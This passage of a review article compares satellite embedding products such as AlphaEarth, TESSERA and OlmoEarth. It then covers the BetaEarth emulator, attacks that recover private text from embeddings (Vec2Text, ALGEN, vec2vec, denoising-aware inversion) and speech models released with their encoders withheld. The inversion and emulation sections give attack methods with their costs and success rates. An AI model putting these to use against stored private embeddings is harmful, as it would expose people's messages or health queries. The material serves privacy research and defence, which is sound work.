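3. The researcher sets some points aside for testing, ideally from a separate area. Neighbouring squares are so alike that testing on them makes a map look better than it is.
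4. The program fits a simple classifier to the remaining points.
5. It applies the classifier to all of the district's million vectors.

A nearest-neighbour classifier needs no training. It gives each square the label of the most similar labelled vector, or the most common label among several of the most similar. For example, if vectors had three numbers instead of 64, a maize field might be (0.8, 0.6, 0) and a wood (0, 0.6, 0.8). A new square at (0.6, 0.8, 0) would have a dot product of 0.96 with the field and 0.48 with the wood, so the classifier would label it maize.

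A linear classifier learns one weight for each of the 64 numbers, plus a constant b. With y = 1 for maize and 0 for everything else, it chooses the b and the list of weights w that minimise

Σᵢ (yᵢ − w · eᵢ − b)² + λ|w|²

where eᵢ is the vector at point i. It labels a square as maize if w · e + b is above 0.5. A larger λ keeps the weights small, which helps to stop the classifier from fitting accidents of a small sample. Both methods run on a laptop.

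Researchers have adapted this procedure to different problems. The wildfire study adds up the roughly 10,000 vectors in each square kilometre of Victoria, Australia, and rescales the total to length 1 before estimating where fires are likely. *Exploring the potential of AlphaEarth and TESSERA embeddings* (2026) maps local climate zones (types of neighbourhood that affect temperature differently) in five Swiss cities. *Better Together* (2026) joins AlphaEarth's 64 numbers to the 128 from TESSERA, an open rival, to test whether the two contain different information.

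### Google's own tests

Google's headline result is an average error 23.9% lower than the next-best method's. Brown and colleagues compared AlphaEarth with nine alternatives:

- three sets of features designed by people, called CCDC, MOSAIKS and composites, which summarise satellite images with fixed rules
- three learned models, SatCLIP, Prithvi and Clay
- three controls, namely a place's coordinates, its coordinates with its elevation, and an encoder trained on ImageNet's ordinary photographs

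The next-best method varied between tests, so AlphaEarth had to beat the strongest of the nine each time. That is a demanding standard, but the nine did not include TESSERA or OlmoEarth, which have since become AlphaEarth's main rivals.

The advantage shrinks when labels are scarce, although Google DeepMind promoted the model as especially good in that situation. The 23.9% reduction applies to the largest training samples, usually 200 to 300 points per class. The average reduction was 10.4% with ten points per class and 4.18% with one.

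The average also covers tasks with very different results. For evapotranspiration, AlphaEarth explained 58% of the variation and no other method explained more than 20%. For emissivity, which describes how readily a surface gives off heat, AlphaEarth explained 72% and MOSAIKS explained 69%. AlphaEarth had no clear advantage for Ethiopian crops.

AlphaEarth was also weak at detecting changes in land use without labelled examples. In that test, a program compared the vectors for two years and reported a change if they differed by more than a set amount. AlphaEarth scored 71.4% and the encoder trained on ordinary photographs scored 72.9%, a difference within the margin of error. When the classifier was trained on labelled examples of change, AlphaEarth reached 79.3% and the next-best method 71.5%.

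Google added crop data from the Cropland Data Layer, the US government's annual crop map, to the training data for version 2.1, the model that produced the published vectors. Anyone who maps American crops with the vectors and checks the result against that layer is therefore partly testing the model on its own training data.

### Tests by other researchers

The most detailed comparison comes from a competitor, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). *OlmoEarth v1.3* (Tseng, Bastani and colleagues, 2026) compares Google's published vectors with those of TESSERA v2 and Ai2's new model. It repeats eight of Google's 15 tests, with training samples of the same size, and adds three crop-mapping tests.

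The simplest classifier takes a vote among the 20 nearest neighbours. Its accuracy over the eight tests averages 66.4% with AlphaEarth, 67.3% with TESSERA and 68.6% with OlmoEarth's 128-number vectors. OlmoEarth beat AlphaEarth on all eight, by margins from 0.1 points for American trees to 4.9 points for African cropland. Most of these margins are small, but the tests are unlikely to be biased against AlphaEarth, because Google developed AlphaEarth and chose the tests.

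The choice of classifier can matter more than the choice of vectors. For Ethiopian crops, a linear classifier with no penalty on large weights (λ = 0) scored 68.5% with AlphaEarth and 68.1% with TESSERA. With λ = 1, AlphaEarth fell to 66.2% and TESSERA rose to 79.6%. A user who tried only λ = 0 would have concluded that the two products were equally good. Without the penalty, the classifier probably overfits on TESSERA's longer vectors, because it has to learn 129 numbers per class from only 196 training points, 49 for each of four classes.

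AlphaEarth did much worse on the three added tests, which ask for a map of crop types instead of labels for separate points. The score is intersection over union. If a map and the truth each mark 100 squares as wheat and 60 of them coincide, the two together cover 140 squares and the score is 60/140 = 43%. Averaged over crops, the scores were:

| Vectors | Mainland France | Overseas France | Overseas France, on a territory left out of training |
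|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEarth, 64 numbers | 39.1% | 27.7% | 15.8% |
| TESSERA v2, 128 numbers | 58.3% | 34.2% | 19.1% |
| OlmoEarth v1.3, 128 numbers | 58.6% | 36.7% | 24.9% |
| OlmoEarth v1.3, first 64 numbers | 53.4% | 35.2% | 21.5% |

Vector length explains little of AlphaEarth's shortfall in mainland France, since OlmoEarth scored 14.3 points higher with the same number of entries. OlmoEarth had an advantage because Tseng and colleagues used validation data from that benchmark while designing it, but TESSERA did almost as well as OlmoEarth. Tseng and colleagues used only linear classifiers for these maps. AlphaEarth had benefited from more complex classifiers on the other eight tests, so a small neural network might have narrowed the gap.

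Ai2's *OlmoEarth v1.3* also reports a wider comparison, in which the new model's vectors came first on 20 of 27 tests. Ai2 ran all of these tests itself, but the French result is large enough to be hard to dismiss, and anyone can download all three sets of vectors and check it.

Other researchers have had mixed results. *Inferring Height from Earth Embeddings* (2026) reviews several studies, including one that estimated the mass of living vegetation in the Las Piedras River basin. In that study, simple spectral indices, which combine a few colours from a satellite image by a fixed formula, outperformed AlphaEarth's vectors with both methods the researchers tried. The paper also describes improvements in forecasting river flow and other water conditions. In one set of experiments, adding satellite embeddings to existing models reduced their prediction errors by 13.8% to 23.3%.

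Researchers have also tried to work out what the individual entries of the embedding vector mean. *Characterizing AlphaEarth Embedding Geometry for Agentic Environmental Reasoning* (2026) describes a "dictionary" by Rahman that links single entries to environmental properties. Rahman also found that all 64 entries together can reconstruct most of the environmental variables studied. However, Google warns on its dataset page that the entries "are not independently interpretable".

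An entry in an embedding vector may rise and fall with temperature across the planet and still depend on other things in a particular valley. Rotating all the vectors together would leave every cosine similarity unchanged but mix up the entries, so a retrained model could store the same information along different axes. A dictionary of what each entry represents is useful for exploring the current dataset, but it might not apply to the next version of the model.

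### What users cannot do without the encoder

The published AlphaEarth vectors start in 2017, although Landsat satellites have photographed the Earth since 1972. A researcher studying a forest that loggers cleared in 2010 can find images from that time but no vectors. There are also no published vectors for images from drones or commercial satellites. Annual vectors are poorly suited to events within a year, such as a flood in May that drains by July.

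Results from OlmoEarth suggest how much users may lose because they cannot fine-tune AlphaEarth. Tseng and colleagues tested the same version of their encoder both frozen and fine-tuned. Fine-tuning raised the score from 54.4% to 64.1% on crops in mainland France, using only Sentinel-2 images, and from 32.8% to 42.7% on South African crops. However, fine-tuning requires the original images, graphics processors and someone who knows how to use them.

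The conservation project Global Mangrove Watch's existing method mapped mangroves once a year with an F1 score of 95.3%. The F1 score penalises both missed mangroves and false alarms. *OlmoEarth* reports that a fine-tuned model reached 98.1% and could produce a new map every month.

Finding the cause of an error is harder still. One of the two Sentinel-1 radar satellites failed in December 2021, so the encoder had fewer radar images from 2022 onwards. If a place's vector changes between 2021 and 2022, the cause may be a change in the land or the loss of those images. Someone with the encoder could recompute the 2021 vector without the failed satellite's images and see whether the difference disappears. Users who have only the published vectors must compare them with other evidence, such as photographs of the place. Google says that some artefacts from satellite tracks and missing data remain,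 but that they rarely affect results much.

Users also have to trust that the vectors have the same scale everywhere. *Assessing the Physical Interpretability of AlphaEarth Foundation Embeddings* (2026), a test of crop mapping, applies no scaling of its own because it assumes the model's internal processing is consistent across all samples. The assumption is reasonable, but Google's users cannot inspect the processing.

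Tseng and colleagues' results show how the published vectors perform on eight of Google's tests but cannot confirm the paper's figures, because those are for version 2.0. Some researchers have tried to get around these limits with BetaEarth, an emulator trained to imitate the published vectors.

### What users gain from ready-made vectors

For many users, it is convenient not to have to run an encoder. Tseng and colleagues estimate that when they map a large area with an earlier version of OlmoEarth, running the model accounts for 98% of the cost, and fetching and preparing the images for 2%. Google paid to run its own model once, and thousands of later maps can use the resulting embeddings. A ministry or conservation group without machine-learning specialists can therefore make a first map.

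More than 50 organisations, including the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization, tested the dataset before its release. MapBiomas, which maps land use in Brazil, told Google that the vectors could make its maps more accurate and faster to produce. Google selected these comments for its announcement, so they are weak evidence of how well the vectors work, but they show that established mapping groups found a use for them. *OlmoEarth* argues, however, that retrieving and using ready-made vectors still takes expertise, and that the best results may require training a decoder on top of them.

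A fixed dataset also makes some comparisons easier. If two teams map the same district from the same AlphaEarth vectors and get different results, the cause must be their labels or their classifiers. If each team had run an open encoder itself, the difference might also come from their choice of images or settings.

AlphaEarth's coverage has been another advantage, since it includes the world's land for all nine years from 2017 to 2025. In October 2026, OlmoEarth had global vectors for 2023 to 2025 but covered only selected countries for 2017 to 2022. *Better Together* could use only 2024 in its comparison because TESSERA did not yet have global vectors for other years.

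### How AlphaEarth compares with open alternatives

Fang and colleagues surveyed seven embedding products that were available in December 2025. Google's was the only one with both proprietary code and proprietary weights. The table adds OlmoEarth v1.3, which came later:

| Product | Width of area per vector | Years | Numbers per vector | Encoder weights | Licence for the vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
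| AlphaEarth | 10 m | 2017–2025 | 64 | Withheld | CC BY 4.0 |
| TESSERA | 10 m | 2017–2025 | 128 | Public | CC0 |
| OlmoEarth v1.3 | 10 m | 2023–2025, earlier years in part | 128 or 64 | Public | OlmoEarth licence |
| Presto | 10 m, Togo only | 2019–2020 | 128 | Public | CC BY 4.0 |
| Earth Index | 320 m | 2024 | 384 | Public | CC BY 4.0 |
| Major TOM | 2.1–3.6 km | 2015–2024, in part | 2,048 | Public | CC BY-SA 4.0 |
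| Clay | 5.1 km | 2018–2023, in part | 768 | Public | ODC-By 1.0 |
| Copernicus-Embed | 0.25° | 2021 | 768 | Public | CC BY 4.0 |

Products whose vectors each cover a larger area are mainly useful for finding similar places. Products with one vector per 10-metre square are better for detailed maps, so TESSERA and OlmoEarth are the closest substitutes for AlphaEarth.

Researchers at the University of Cambridge and their partners developed TESSERA, which uses images from Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2. ESA's *Tessera AI model offers accessible way to view Earth* (2026) notes that TESSERA's vectors are free and require no registration, and that anyone may modify the model. TESSERA computes each vector from the history of a single square, while AlphaEarth also uses the square's surroundings. Each TESSERA vector takes up 132 bytes, about twice the size of an AlphaEarth vector.

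OlmoEarth is the most open of these releases, since Ai2 has published its weights, training data and training code. Users can therefore compute vectors for new periods themselves. Since April 2026, Ai2 has also offered custom exports through its online platform, as announced in *Introducing OlmoEarth embeddings* (Johnson, Bastani and colleagues, 2026).

Which of the three products is the most open depends on whether openness is judged by the licence or by how much of the model can be downloaded. CC BY 4.0 lets a mining company or an army use AlphaEarth's vectors as long as it credits Google. Ai2's licence for the first OlmoEarth restricts military and defence work and the extractive industries, even though the same company or army could download everything needed to run the model. TESSERA's CC0 dedication imposes no conditions, not even credit.

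File formats are a smaller obstacle, but they still slow users down. AlphaEarth's vectors come as GeoTIFF files, a common format for map images, while OlmoEarth uses Zarr, a format for very large arrays. Fang and colleagues found that the images in Google's files were stored upside down, so standard mapping programs could not load them without conversion. They added all seven products to TorchGeo, a free software library, which reduces a job that once involved four or more code repositories to about 20 lines of code. Users can download AlphaEarth's vectors and work with them on their own computers, so the complaint in IBM Research's *Leading the way in open Earth observation AI* that AlphaEarth is bound to a proprietary environment is true of the encoder but not the vectors.

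Others have made embeddings as good as or better than AlphaEarth's without access to its weights. Ai2 did so within 15 months of Google's release and estimates that repeating the final training run would cost about $2,720 in rented computing time, excluding salaries, failed experiments and the cost of running the model over the whole planet. The figure is so low partly because the Sentinel and Landsat images are public, whereas LAION had to collect its own images before it could train a substitute for CLIP.

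## Experiments that recover a withheld model or its inputs from published embeddings

Published vectors can help outsiders imitate the withheld encoder or recover its inputs. To imitate the encoder, they train a new model on the vectors and the inputs behind them, so that it turns similar inputs into similar vectors. This requires inputs that outsiders can get, such as satellite images, so the main experiment on imitation uses AlphaEarth's vectors. Outsiders who have only the vectors can try to work out the inputs, which is called inversion. Inversion matters when the inputs are private, such as emails or medical notes, so most research on it uses text.

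### BetaEarth, an emulator of AlphaEarth

*BetaEarth* (Czerkawski, 2026) presents an emulator of Google's AlphaEarth, built at Asterisk Labs without access to the original model's weights. Czerkawski split 62,489 squares of land from Major TOM, a public collection of satellite images, into 49,991 for training, 6,248 for checking progress and 6,250 for the final test. Each square is 10.68 kilometres wide and contains about 1.14 million pixels. Google has published an embedding for nearly every pixel, so the training squares supply up to 57 billion pairs of pixel and embedding.

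For each square, training works like this:

1. The network receives Sentinel-2 images at two levels of processing, a Sentinel-1 radar image, a map of elevation and the day of the year.
2. It predicts 64 numbers for every pixel and scales them to length 1.
3. The program compares each prediction p with Google's published vector t for the same pixel.
4. It adjusts the network's weights to bring the two closer together.

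The loss combines cosine similarity with one-tenth of the mean squared error. Written so that it falls as the match improves, it is

L = (1 − cos(p, t)) + 0.1 × |p − t|² / 64

For vectors of length 1, |p − t|² equals 2 − 2 cos(p, t), so both terms measure the angle. At a cosine of 0.883, the first term is 0.117 and the second is about 0.0004, so the cosine term makes up almost all of the total.

Training took one to two days, according to Asterisk Labs' *Introducing BetaEarth*. The instructions in the lab's *BetaEarth* call for an A100, a graphics processor common in data centres.

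Czerkawski first reported results from only 200 test squares. The latest version of the *BetaEarth* page covers all 6,250. For the variant with the highest cosine similarity, the results were:

| Test squares | Cosine similarity to AlphaEarth | Land-cover accuracy, BetaEarth | Land-cover accuracy, AlphaEarth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.886 | 87.3% | 88.9% |
| 6,250 | 0.883 | 83.6% | 85.6% |

Both sets of vectors scored lower on the larger test, which is more reliable. In both tests, the emulator's vectors were about 98% as accurate as AlphaEarth's. Some pages, such as the model card *betaearth-segformer*, still show figures from the smaller test.

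Asterisk Labs also took inputs away from its default model, a slightly less accurate variant that tolerates missing data:

| Inputs | Cosine similarity | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.872 | 29° |
| No elevation | 0.854 | 31° |
| No radar | 0.848 | 32° |
| Sentinel-2 only | 0.817 | 35° |
| No date | 0.773 | 39° |
| Radar only | 0.710 | 45° |
| Elevation only | 0.541 | 57° |

The emulator needs the date less than the table suggests. A variant trained without the date reached 0.875, so the default model probably loses so much when the date is removed because it learned to rely on the date. Similarly, a variant trained only on ordinary colour images and the date scored 0.834, more than the default model scored when given only its full set of Sentinel-2 bands.

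### How close is 28 degrees?

A cosine of 0.883 corresponds to an angle of 28.0 degrees, and 0.886 to 27.6 degrees. AlphaEarth's vectors for similar land in one region lie much closer together than that. An angle of 28 degrees would be very close if the vectors were spread evenly in all directions, because two unrelated ones would then be about 90 degrees apart.

*From Foundation Embeddings to Cropland Maps* (2026) sorted pixels in the US state of Maine into farmland and everything else, then computed the average direction of each group's embeddings. A pixel's cosine with its own group's average was 0.808, and with the other group's it was 0.599. A model given only the information that a pixel was in Maine and whether it was farmland could therefore score 0.808, or 36 degrees, by always outputting the group's average. BetaEarth does better than this, but by much less than a comparison with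 90 degrees suggests. Its score is an average over many parts of the world, so a fair baseline would apply the same group-average guess to BetaEarth's own test squares.

*Characterizing AlphaEarth Embedding Geometry for Agentic Environmental Reasoning* found that the 64-entry AlphaEarth vectors vary across the continental United States as though they had only about 13 independent directions. If the vectors average to zero, this raises the standard deviation of the cosine between unrelated places from 1/√64 = 0.125 to 1/√13.3 = 0.27. The cosine of 0.541 that BetaEarth reached from elevation alone is then only two standard deviations above chance.

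An experiment on text shows that cosine similarity can be very misleading. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) compared methods that take one encoder's vector for a text and predict the vector a second encoder would give it. One method reached an average cosine of 0.87, and its prediction was closest to the right text's vector 95% of the time. A simpler method reached 0.85, but its prediction was never closest to the right text's vector. The second encoder probably gives all texts rather similar vectors, so even a poor prediction scores well. A similar matching test would be more informative about BetaEarth than its cosine is. It would check whether the real vector nearest to a predicted one, among all those in the square, belongs to the same pixel.

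### Why accuracy survives an imperfect copy

A classifier's output depends only on which side of a boundary a vector is on, so errors in the vector matter only if they move it across. Most directions in a 64-dimensional space run nearly parallel to the boundary between two groups. In Maine, assigning each pixel to the group with the closer average vector classified 90.2% of pixels correctly.

The Maine figures give a rough idea of the size of this effect. The two group averages are 42.2 degrees apart, so the straight-line distance between them is 2 × sin(21.1°) = 0.72. The average pixel is 0.209/0.72 = 0.29 from the boundary. Turning its vector by 28 degrees in a random direction shrinks this distance to 0.29 × 0.883 = 0.26 and adds a sideways error of length sin(28°) = 0.47. Spread over 64 directions, that error typically moves the vector 0.47/√64 = 0.06 towards or away from the boundary,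 so the average pixel would stay on the correct side. If the error is spread over only 13 directions, the typical movement is 0.13, still half the distance. Pixels already near the boundary are more likely to cross it. An emulator that consistently confuses two crops would also do far worse on a map of those crops than this calculation implies.

Land cover is also an easy test of imitation. In one comparison on the Maine data, a linear classifier reached 90.2% accuracy using only the two main directions of variation, against 92.3% using all 64. Two numbers per pixel therefore kept about 98% of the accuracy, the same share that BetaEarth keeps on a different test.

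Accuracy and cosine similarity are only loosely related in BetaEarth's results. The variant with the best land-cover accuracy, 84.0%, has a cosine similarity of 0.873, lower than that of several less accurate variants. The variant that uses only colour images and the date still reaches 82.3%, 3.3 points below AlphaEarth. Asterisk Labs trained a separate classifier for each variant, so these scores do not show whether a classifier trained on Google's vectors would work on BetaEarth's.

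Satellite images reveal a lot about land cover even without AlphaEarth's vectors, so measuring what the vectors contributed would require training the same network on the same images with a different target and comparing the results.

### What BetaEarth did not recover

BetaEarth did not recover AlphaEarth's weights or internal design. Most BetaEarth variants have 105 million weights, compared with about 480 million in the AlphaEarth model Google chose to run. Asterisk Labs states that BetaEarth does not reproduce AlphaEarth's exact outputs, so users should test any map that mixes the two sets of vectors.

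The BetaEarth emulator has no Landsat input and processes one date at a time, while Google's encoder received a whole year of images, as *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes. Averaging BetaEarth's predictions for four or more dates improved the match by up to 13 percentage points, and the best combination of images varied by climate. Most of that benefit came from the first four dates. An emulator that took in a whole year at once could probably match AlphaEarth more closely.

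No one can check how well BetaEarth imitates AlphaEarth outside the published data. Asterisk Labs suggests using it for periods other than calendar years, but all its training targets are annual vectors. The network is trained to predict the same vector from May and October images of the same place in the same year, so it learns to ignore some of what changes between them. That could include the information someone needs to map a flood in May.

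The first two versions of the project page also proposed using BetaEarth to find biases and failures in AlphaEarth. The emulator can suggest places to look. But if it fails on mangroves, for example, the cause may be the 28-degree gap between the models, so a researcher would have to check for the same failure in Google's own vectors.

### Is publishing vectors a risk-free alternative to publishing weights?

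The same early versions argued that releasing embeddings "may not be a risk-free alternative" to releasing weights, but the latest version omits this claim. The claim is right when worded this cautiously. Google withheld the ability to compute vectors for new images, and one small project built a rough substitute, BetaEarth, in a couple of days. Outsiders can run BetaEarth on their own computers and train it further.

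The experiment does not show that the substitute is as good as the original. It also does not show that Google lost much control because of it, since outsiders can also compute vectors for new images with TESSERA or OlmoEarth, which were not trained on Google's vectors. The experiment does not measure harm either. A copied land-cover model has few obvious dangerous uses, so for AlphaEarth the main risk is to Google's commercial position.

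A better-funded imitation could go further. *TESSERA v2* (2026) applied the same principle to its own team's work, training four smaller models to reproduce the vectors of a large one. The team computed and stored the large model's vectors once, then used nearly all the remaining computing on the small models. The training used 1.2 billion pixel histories and 64 H100 graphics processors. This kind of training doesn't need the large model's weights once the vectors are stored, so outsiders could do something similar with vectors that a company publishes. But the TESSERA team also had exactly the inputs that its large model was given, while Asterisk Labs had only some of AlphaEarth's.

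The first condition for emulation is access to the inputs. Brown and colleagues trained AlphaEarth on public data from American, European and Japanese agencies, and each vector comes with a location and a year, so anyone can find matching images. If Google had used private aerial photographs, outsiders would have had to substitute other images and would probably have produced a worse copy.

Emulation also needs many varied pairs of inputs and embeddings. Nobody has established the minimum for AlphaEarth, but a speech model's 20 preset voices would give an emulator almost nothing to learn from.

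Finally, the licences have to allow emulation. Google's CC BY 4.0 licence permits training on the vectors with attribution, and Asterisk Labs released BetaEarth's weights on the same terms. The licence for the images is less clear. Asterisk Labs lists Major TOM's licence as Apache 2.0, which is permissive, while Stewart and colleagues give it as CC BY-SA 4.0 and conclude that embeddings made from the data must carry the same licence. A publisher could forbid emulation in its licence, but that would mainly deter people who intend to publish their copy.

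### Recovering text from its embedding

Inverting an AlphaEarth embedding would reveal little private information, since anyone can download the satellite images. The unCLIP decoder already inverts image embeddings, producing an image with much the same content as the original. Inverting text embeddings is more serious because organisations often store embeddings of private documents for search, and some assume that the text can't be recovered from them.

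An embedding can hold far more information than a short text contains. A token from a vocabulary of 32,000 carries at most 15 bits, so 32 tokens carry at most 480 bits, while an embedding of 768 16-bit numbers can hold 12,288. An encoder could therefore preserve the exact wording of a short text even if its developers trained it only to capture meaning. Because the embedding stays the same size, it must lose detail once a document is long enough.

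*ctELM* (2026) traces research on this risk back to 2020. In the best-known result, *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly. Vec2Text, the system it introduced, uses one model to guess the text from its embedding and another to correct the guess. After each correction, the system embeds the new guess and compares the result with the original embedding, much as CLIP guidance repeatedly scores an unfinished picture.

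Repeating the correction is essential. After a single correction, the original experiment recovered none of the texts exactly in one test, and a later reproduction, *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), recovered 1%. The attacker doesn't need the encoder's weights but must be able to send the encoder new text, as any customer of a commercial embedding service can.

*Information Leakage from Embedding in Large Language Models* (Wan, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) studied a related arrangement, in which a user runs the first layers of a language model and sends the internal vectors to a company that runs the rest. The company receives a vector for every token instead of one for the whole text. The paper's trained method recovered text from the last layer of ChatGLM-6B with an F1 score of 75, a measure of the overlap between recovered and original words, compared with 40 for the better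 of two simpler methods. For a late layer of Llama2-7B, the scores were 66 and 26.

In November 2026, Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, applied Vec2Text to two commercial encoders and an older open one called GTR. They trained the attack on 8.8 million web passages, then tested it on 800 texts of each of five kinds, all 60 to 80 characters long. These are the shares it recovered exactly, ignoring capital letters and surrounding spaces:

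| Kind of text | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Mistral mistral-embed | GTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related prompts | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General prompts | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Paraphrased general prompts | 19.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Short pieces of code | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

The rates are well below 92%, but Elaasar and Lopes allowed only five rounds of correction and did not search among alternative guesses. Morris and colleagues found that more searching always helped. An attacker who ran more rounds and searched more guesses would probably do better, so an organisation should not treat these figures as an upper limit.

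The health prompts are questions that people typed to a chatbot, selected by keyword, and many probably follow patterns such as "What are the symptoms of...". This makes them easier to guess, so the 47.4% may not apply to patients' records. Elaasar and Lopes trained each attack only once and did not test how well a model would guess the text without the embedding. A model would rarely guess a particular 70-character sentence by luck, so the lack of this test matters little for exact matches. It is a bigger problem for their finding that even the inexact reconstructions of ordinary prose were close to the originals in meaning, because fluent sentences on common subjects tend to score well on measures of similarity in meaning.

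Training all three attacks took about 773 GPU hours. The attack on OpenAI's encoder took about 308 of those hours, or two and a half days on five GPUs. A university group or small company could afford that.

### Attacks that need less access

Later methods reduce what an attacker needs. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes two of them, ALGEN and Zero2Text. The table adds vec2vec, the method from *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* that chose the right text 95% of the time:

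| Method | Can the attacker query the encoder? | What else the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Vec2Text | Yes | Millions of texts to embed, and training for each encoder |
| ALGEN | Yes | A few leaked vectors, and a text generator trained for a different encoder |
| Zero2Text | Yes | A language model, with no advance training |
| vec2vec (translation only) | No | Many vectors from the unknown encoder, and a known encoder |

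Vec2vec translates vectors from one encoder's space into another's without needing any text that both encoders have embedded. This works because different encoders tend to arrange texts in similar patterns. If messages about rent are close to messages about mortgages and far from recipes in one space, they are probably arranged that way in the other. Vec2vec maps each encoder's vectors into a shared space with a separate small network, and trains the networks to line up the two patterns.

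When vec2vec translated embeddings from the Granite encoder to GTR, the translated vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.80 with the true GTR vectors, and 99% of them were closest to the right text's true vector. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) also translates embeddings between encoders, but it uses linear transformations, which are much simpler than neural networks.

After translating unknown vectors into the space of a public encoder, someone still needs an inverter to recover the text. They can use one built for that encoder, though errors in the translation will make it less accurate. A publisher who keeps both the texts and the encoder secret therefore makes inversion harder but cannot rely on that secrecy alone to prevent it.

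### Does adding noise protect the text?

The simplest defence is to add a small random number to each entry before storing or publishing a vector. If the vector has length 1 and d entries, and the noise has standard deviation σ, its cosine with the original becomes about

1 / √(1 + dσ²)

For a vector with 768 entries, noise of 0.01 leaves a cosine of 0.96 with the original, so search should still work well. Noise of 0.05 lowers the cosine to 0.59, which hides more information but also makes the vector less useful.

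Morris and colleagues tested noise as a defence against an inverter trained on clean vectors. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) tests an attacker who knows about the noise and trains a model to remove it before inverting the vectors. Real texts occupy only a small part of the space of possible vectors, so a model can learn which clean vector a noisy one probably came from. A defence that works only against an unprepared attacker is a poor basis for publishing data, because the publisher cannot add more noise to copies already downloaded.

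Elaasar and Lopes recommend controlling access to stored embeddings and deleting them on the same schedule as the texts. Morris and colleagues argue that embeddings deserve the same technical, and perhaps legal, protection as the text. The evidence supports this advice when the texts are short and anyone can query the encoder. Suppose a clinic wants to share 10,000 patient messages with researchers and publishes their embeddings instead. An attack that recovered 5% of the messages word for word would expose 500 of them, and the clinic could not take them back. It would be safer to let approved researchers use the embeddings on the clinic's own computers, or to publish only totals and averages over large groups of patients.

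## Models released with one part withheld to prevent misuse

Google published enough vectors for Asterisk Labs to build BetaEarth. Speech models come with far fewer voice embeddings, and some developers withhold the encoder to stop people from imitating a voice without permission. Whether this works depends on how well the restriction holds for that model and how easily an impostor can get an unrestricted one.

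### How a speech generator copies a voice

Liu, Tacnet and colleagues (2026), in *Voxtral TTS*, describe the process for Mistral's model:

1. The encoder divides a recording of 3 to 30 seconds into frames of 0.08 seconds. It describes each frame with 37 whole numbers. One of them, with 8,192 possible values, mainly represents what the person is saying. The other 36, with 21 possible values each, represent how it sounds.
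2. The generator receives these numbers, followed by the text it has to speak.
3. It predicts the first number of each new frame, and a smaller network predicts the other 36.
4. A decoder turns the new frames into sound.

A ten-second recording becomes 125 frames, or 4,625 numbers, which fit in about 2.7 kilobytes. The voice embedding is therefore a sequence of short lists rather than a single vector. In training, the generator learned to predict a recording from its transcript and a separate reference recording. It could do this well only by continuing in the reference voice.

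The encoder only prepares the generator's input, and a ready-made voice embedding can replace that step. The ability to imitate a voice is in the generator, so withholding the encoder makes this ability hard to use but leaves it in the published weights.

### MegaTTS 3, Kyutai TTS and Voxtral TTS

| | MegaTTS 3 | Kyutai TTS | Voxtral TTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer and date | ByteDance, March 2025 | Kyutai, July 2025 | Mistral AI, March 2026 |
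| Published | Generator and ready-made voices | Generator and hundreds of ready-made voices | Generator and 20 preset voices |
| Withheld | Encoder weights | Encoder | Encoder weights |
| Stated reason | "Security issues" | To prevent abuse and cloning without consent | None in its announcement |
| How to get a new voice | Send a recording to ByteDance for checking | Donate a voice to the public collection | Use Mistral's own service |
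| Licence | Apache 2.0 | CC BY 4.0 | CC BY-NC 4.0 |

ByteDance does not say what the security issues are, but it checks that uploaded voices are "free from safety issues", which suggests it is worried about misuse. It offers to encode voices for academic datasets and describes the project as mainly academic, although the Apache licence allows commercial use.

Kyutai gives the fullest explanation for withholding part of its model. It considered watermarking instead, which hides a signal in generated speech so that others can identify the speech later. Kyutai rejected watermarking because users of an open model can easily switch it off, and because the watermarks in existing speech models did not survive simple processing in its early experiments.

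Kyutai also asked volunteers to donate their voices. Between June 2025 and February 2026 it received 374 submissions, of which 228 passed its checks, according to Kyutai's description of the collection. Kyutai publishes the donated voices under CC0, which lets anyone use them for any purpose, so a person who wants the model to speak in their own voice has to offer that voice to everyone. Kyutai's *Privacy Policy* lets donors withdraw consent at any time, but Kyutai cannot delete copies that others have already downloaded.

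Kyutai chose at least one of its voices on the basis of copyright rather than consent. The collection includes a 1940 recording of Charles de Gaulle, who died in 1970 and so could not consent. The maintainers included it because they assumed that a recording from 1940 was in the public domain.

Mistral gives no safety reason for its restriction. Its announcement, *Speaking of Voxtral* (2026), advertises voice copying as a strength and says the model can adapt to a new voice from as little as three seconds of audio. Mistral's own service costs $0.016 per 1,000 characters of generated speech, or about 86 cents an hour at 900 characters a minute. That price would deter few impostors, but a company that runs the encoder itself can see what its customers upload and close their accounts.

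Mistral withheld the encoder, so VentureBeat (2026) was wrong to report that it was releasing the "full model weights". In the same article, Mistral's Pierre Stock says the company is willing to give weights to businesses and help them customise the models. VentureBeat describes Mistral's strategy as attracting users with open weights and earning money from services, including customisation. Withholding the encoder fits that strategy, but Mistral has not given this as its reason.

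Earlier Voxtral models had Apache 2.0 licences (Slator, *Mistral Completes Voxtral Speech Stack With Launch of Text-to-Speech Model*, 2026), but the new text-to-speech model's licence forbids commercial use. According to Mistral's model card, this is because the preset voices come from recordings with the same restriction.

Liu and colleagues asked native speakers to compare Mistral's Voxtral with ElevenLabs Flash v2.5, a commercial rival. The listeners preferred Voxtral 58.3% of the time when both models used their standard voices, and 68.4% of the time when both copied a voice from a recording. Copying a voice requires the encoder, which Mistral withheld, so outsiders can repeat the second test only through Mistral's service.

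### Chameleon and VibeVoice

Other kinds of model have had similar restrictions. In June 2024, Meta (2024) published two versions of Chameleon, with 7 billion and 34 billion weights, under a research-only licence. Chameleon can take in any combination of text and images and produce both, but the published versions could produce only text. The speech companies, by contrast, withheld the means of adding a new input. Meta said it had tuned the models for safety but that "risks remain", and that it was not releasing image generation "at this time". It did not specify the risks. It hoped researchers would use the models to design ways of detecting and reducing harm.

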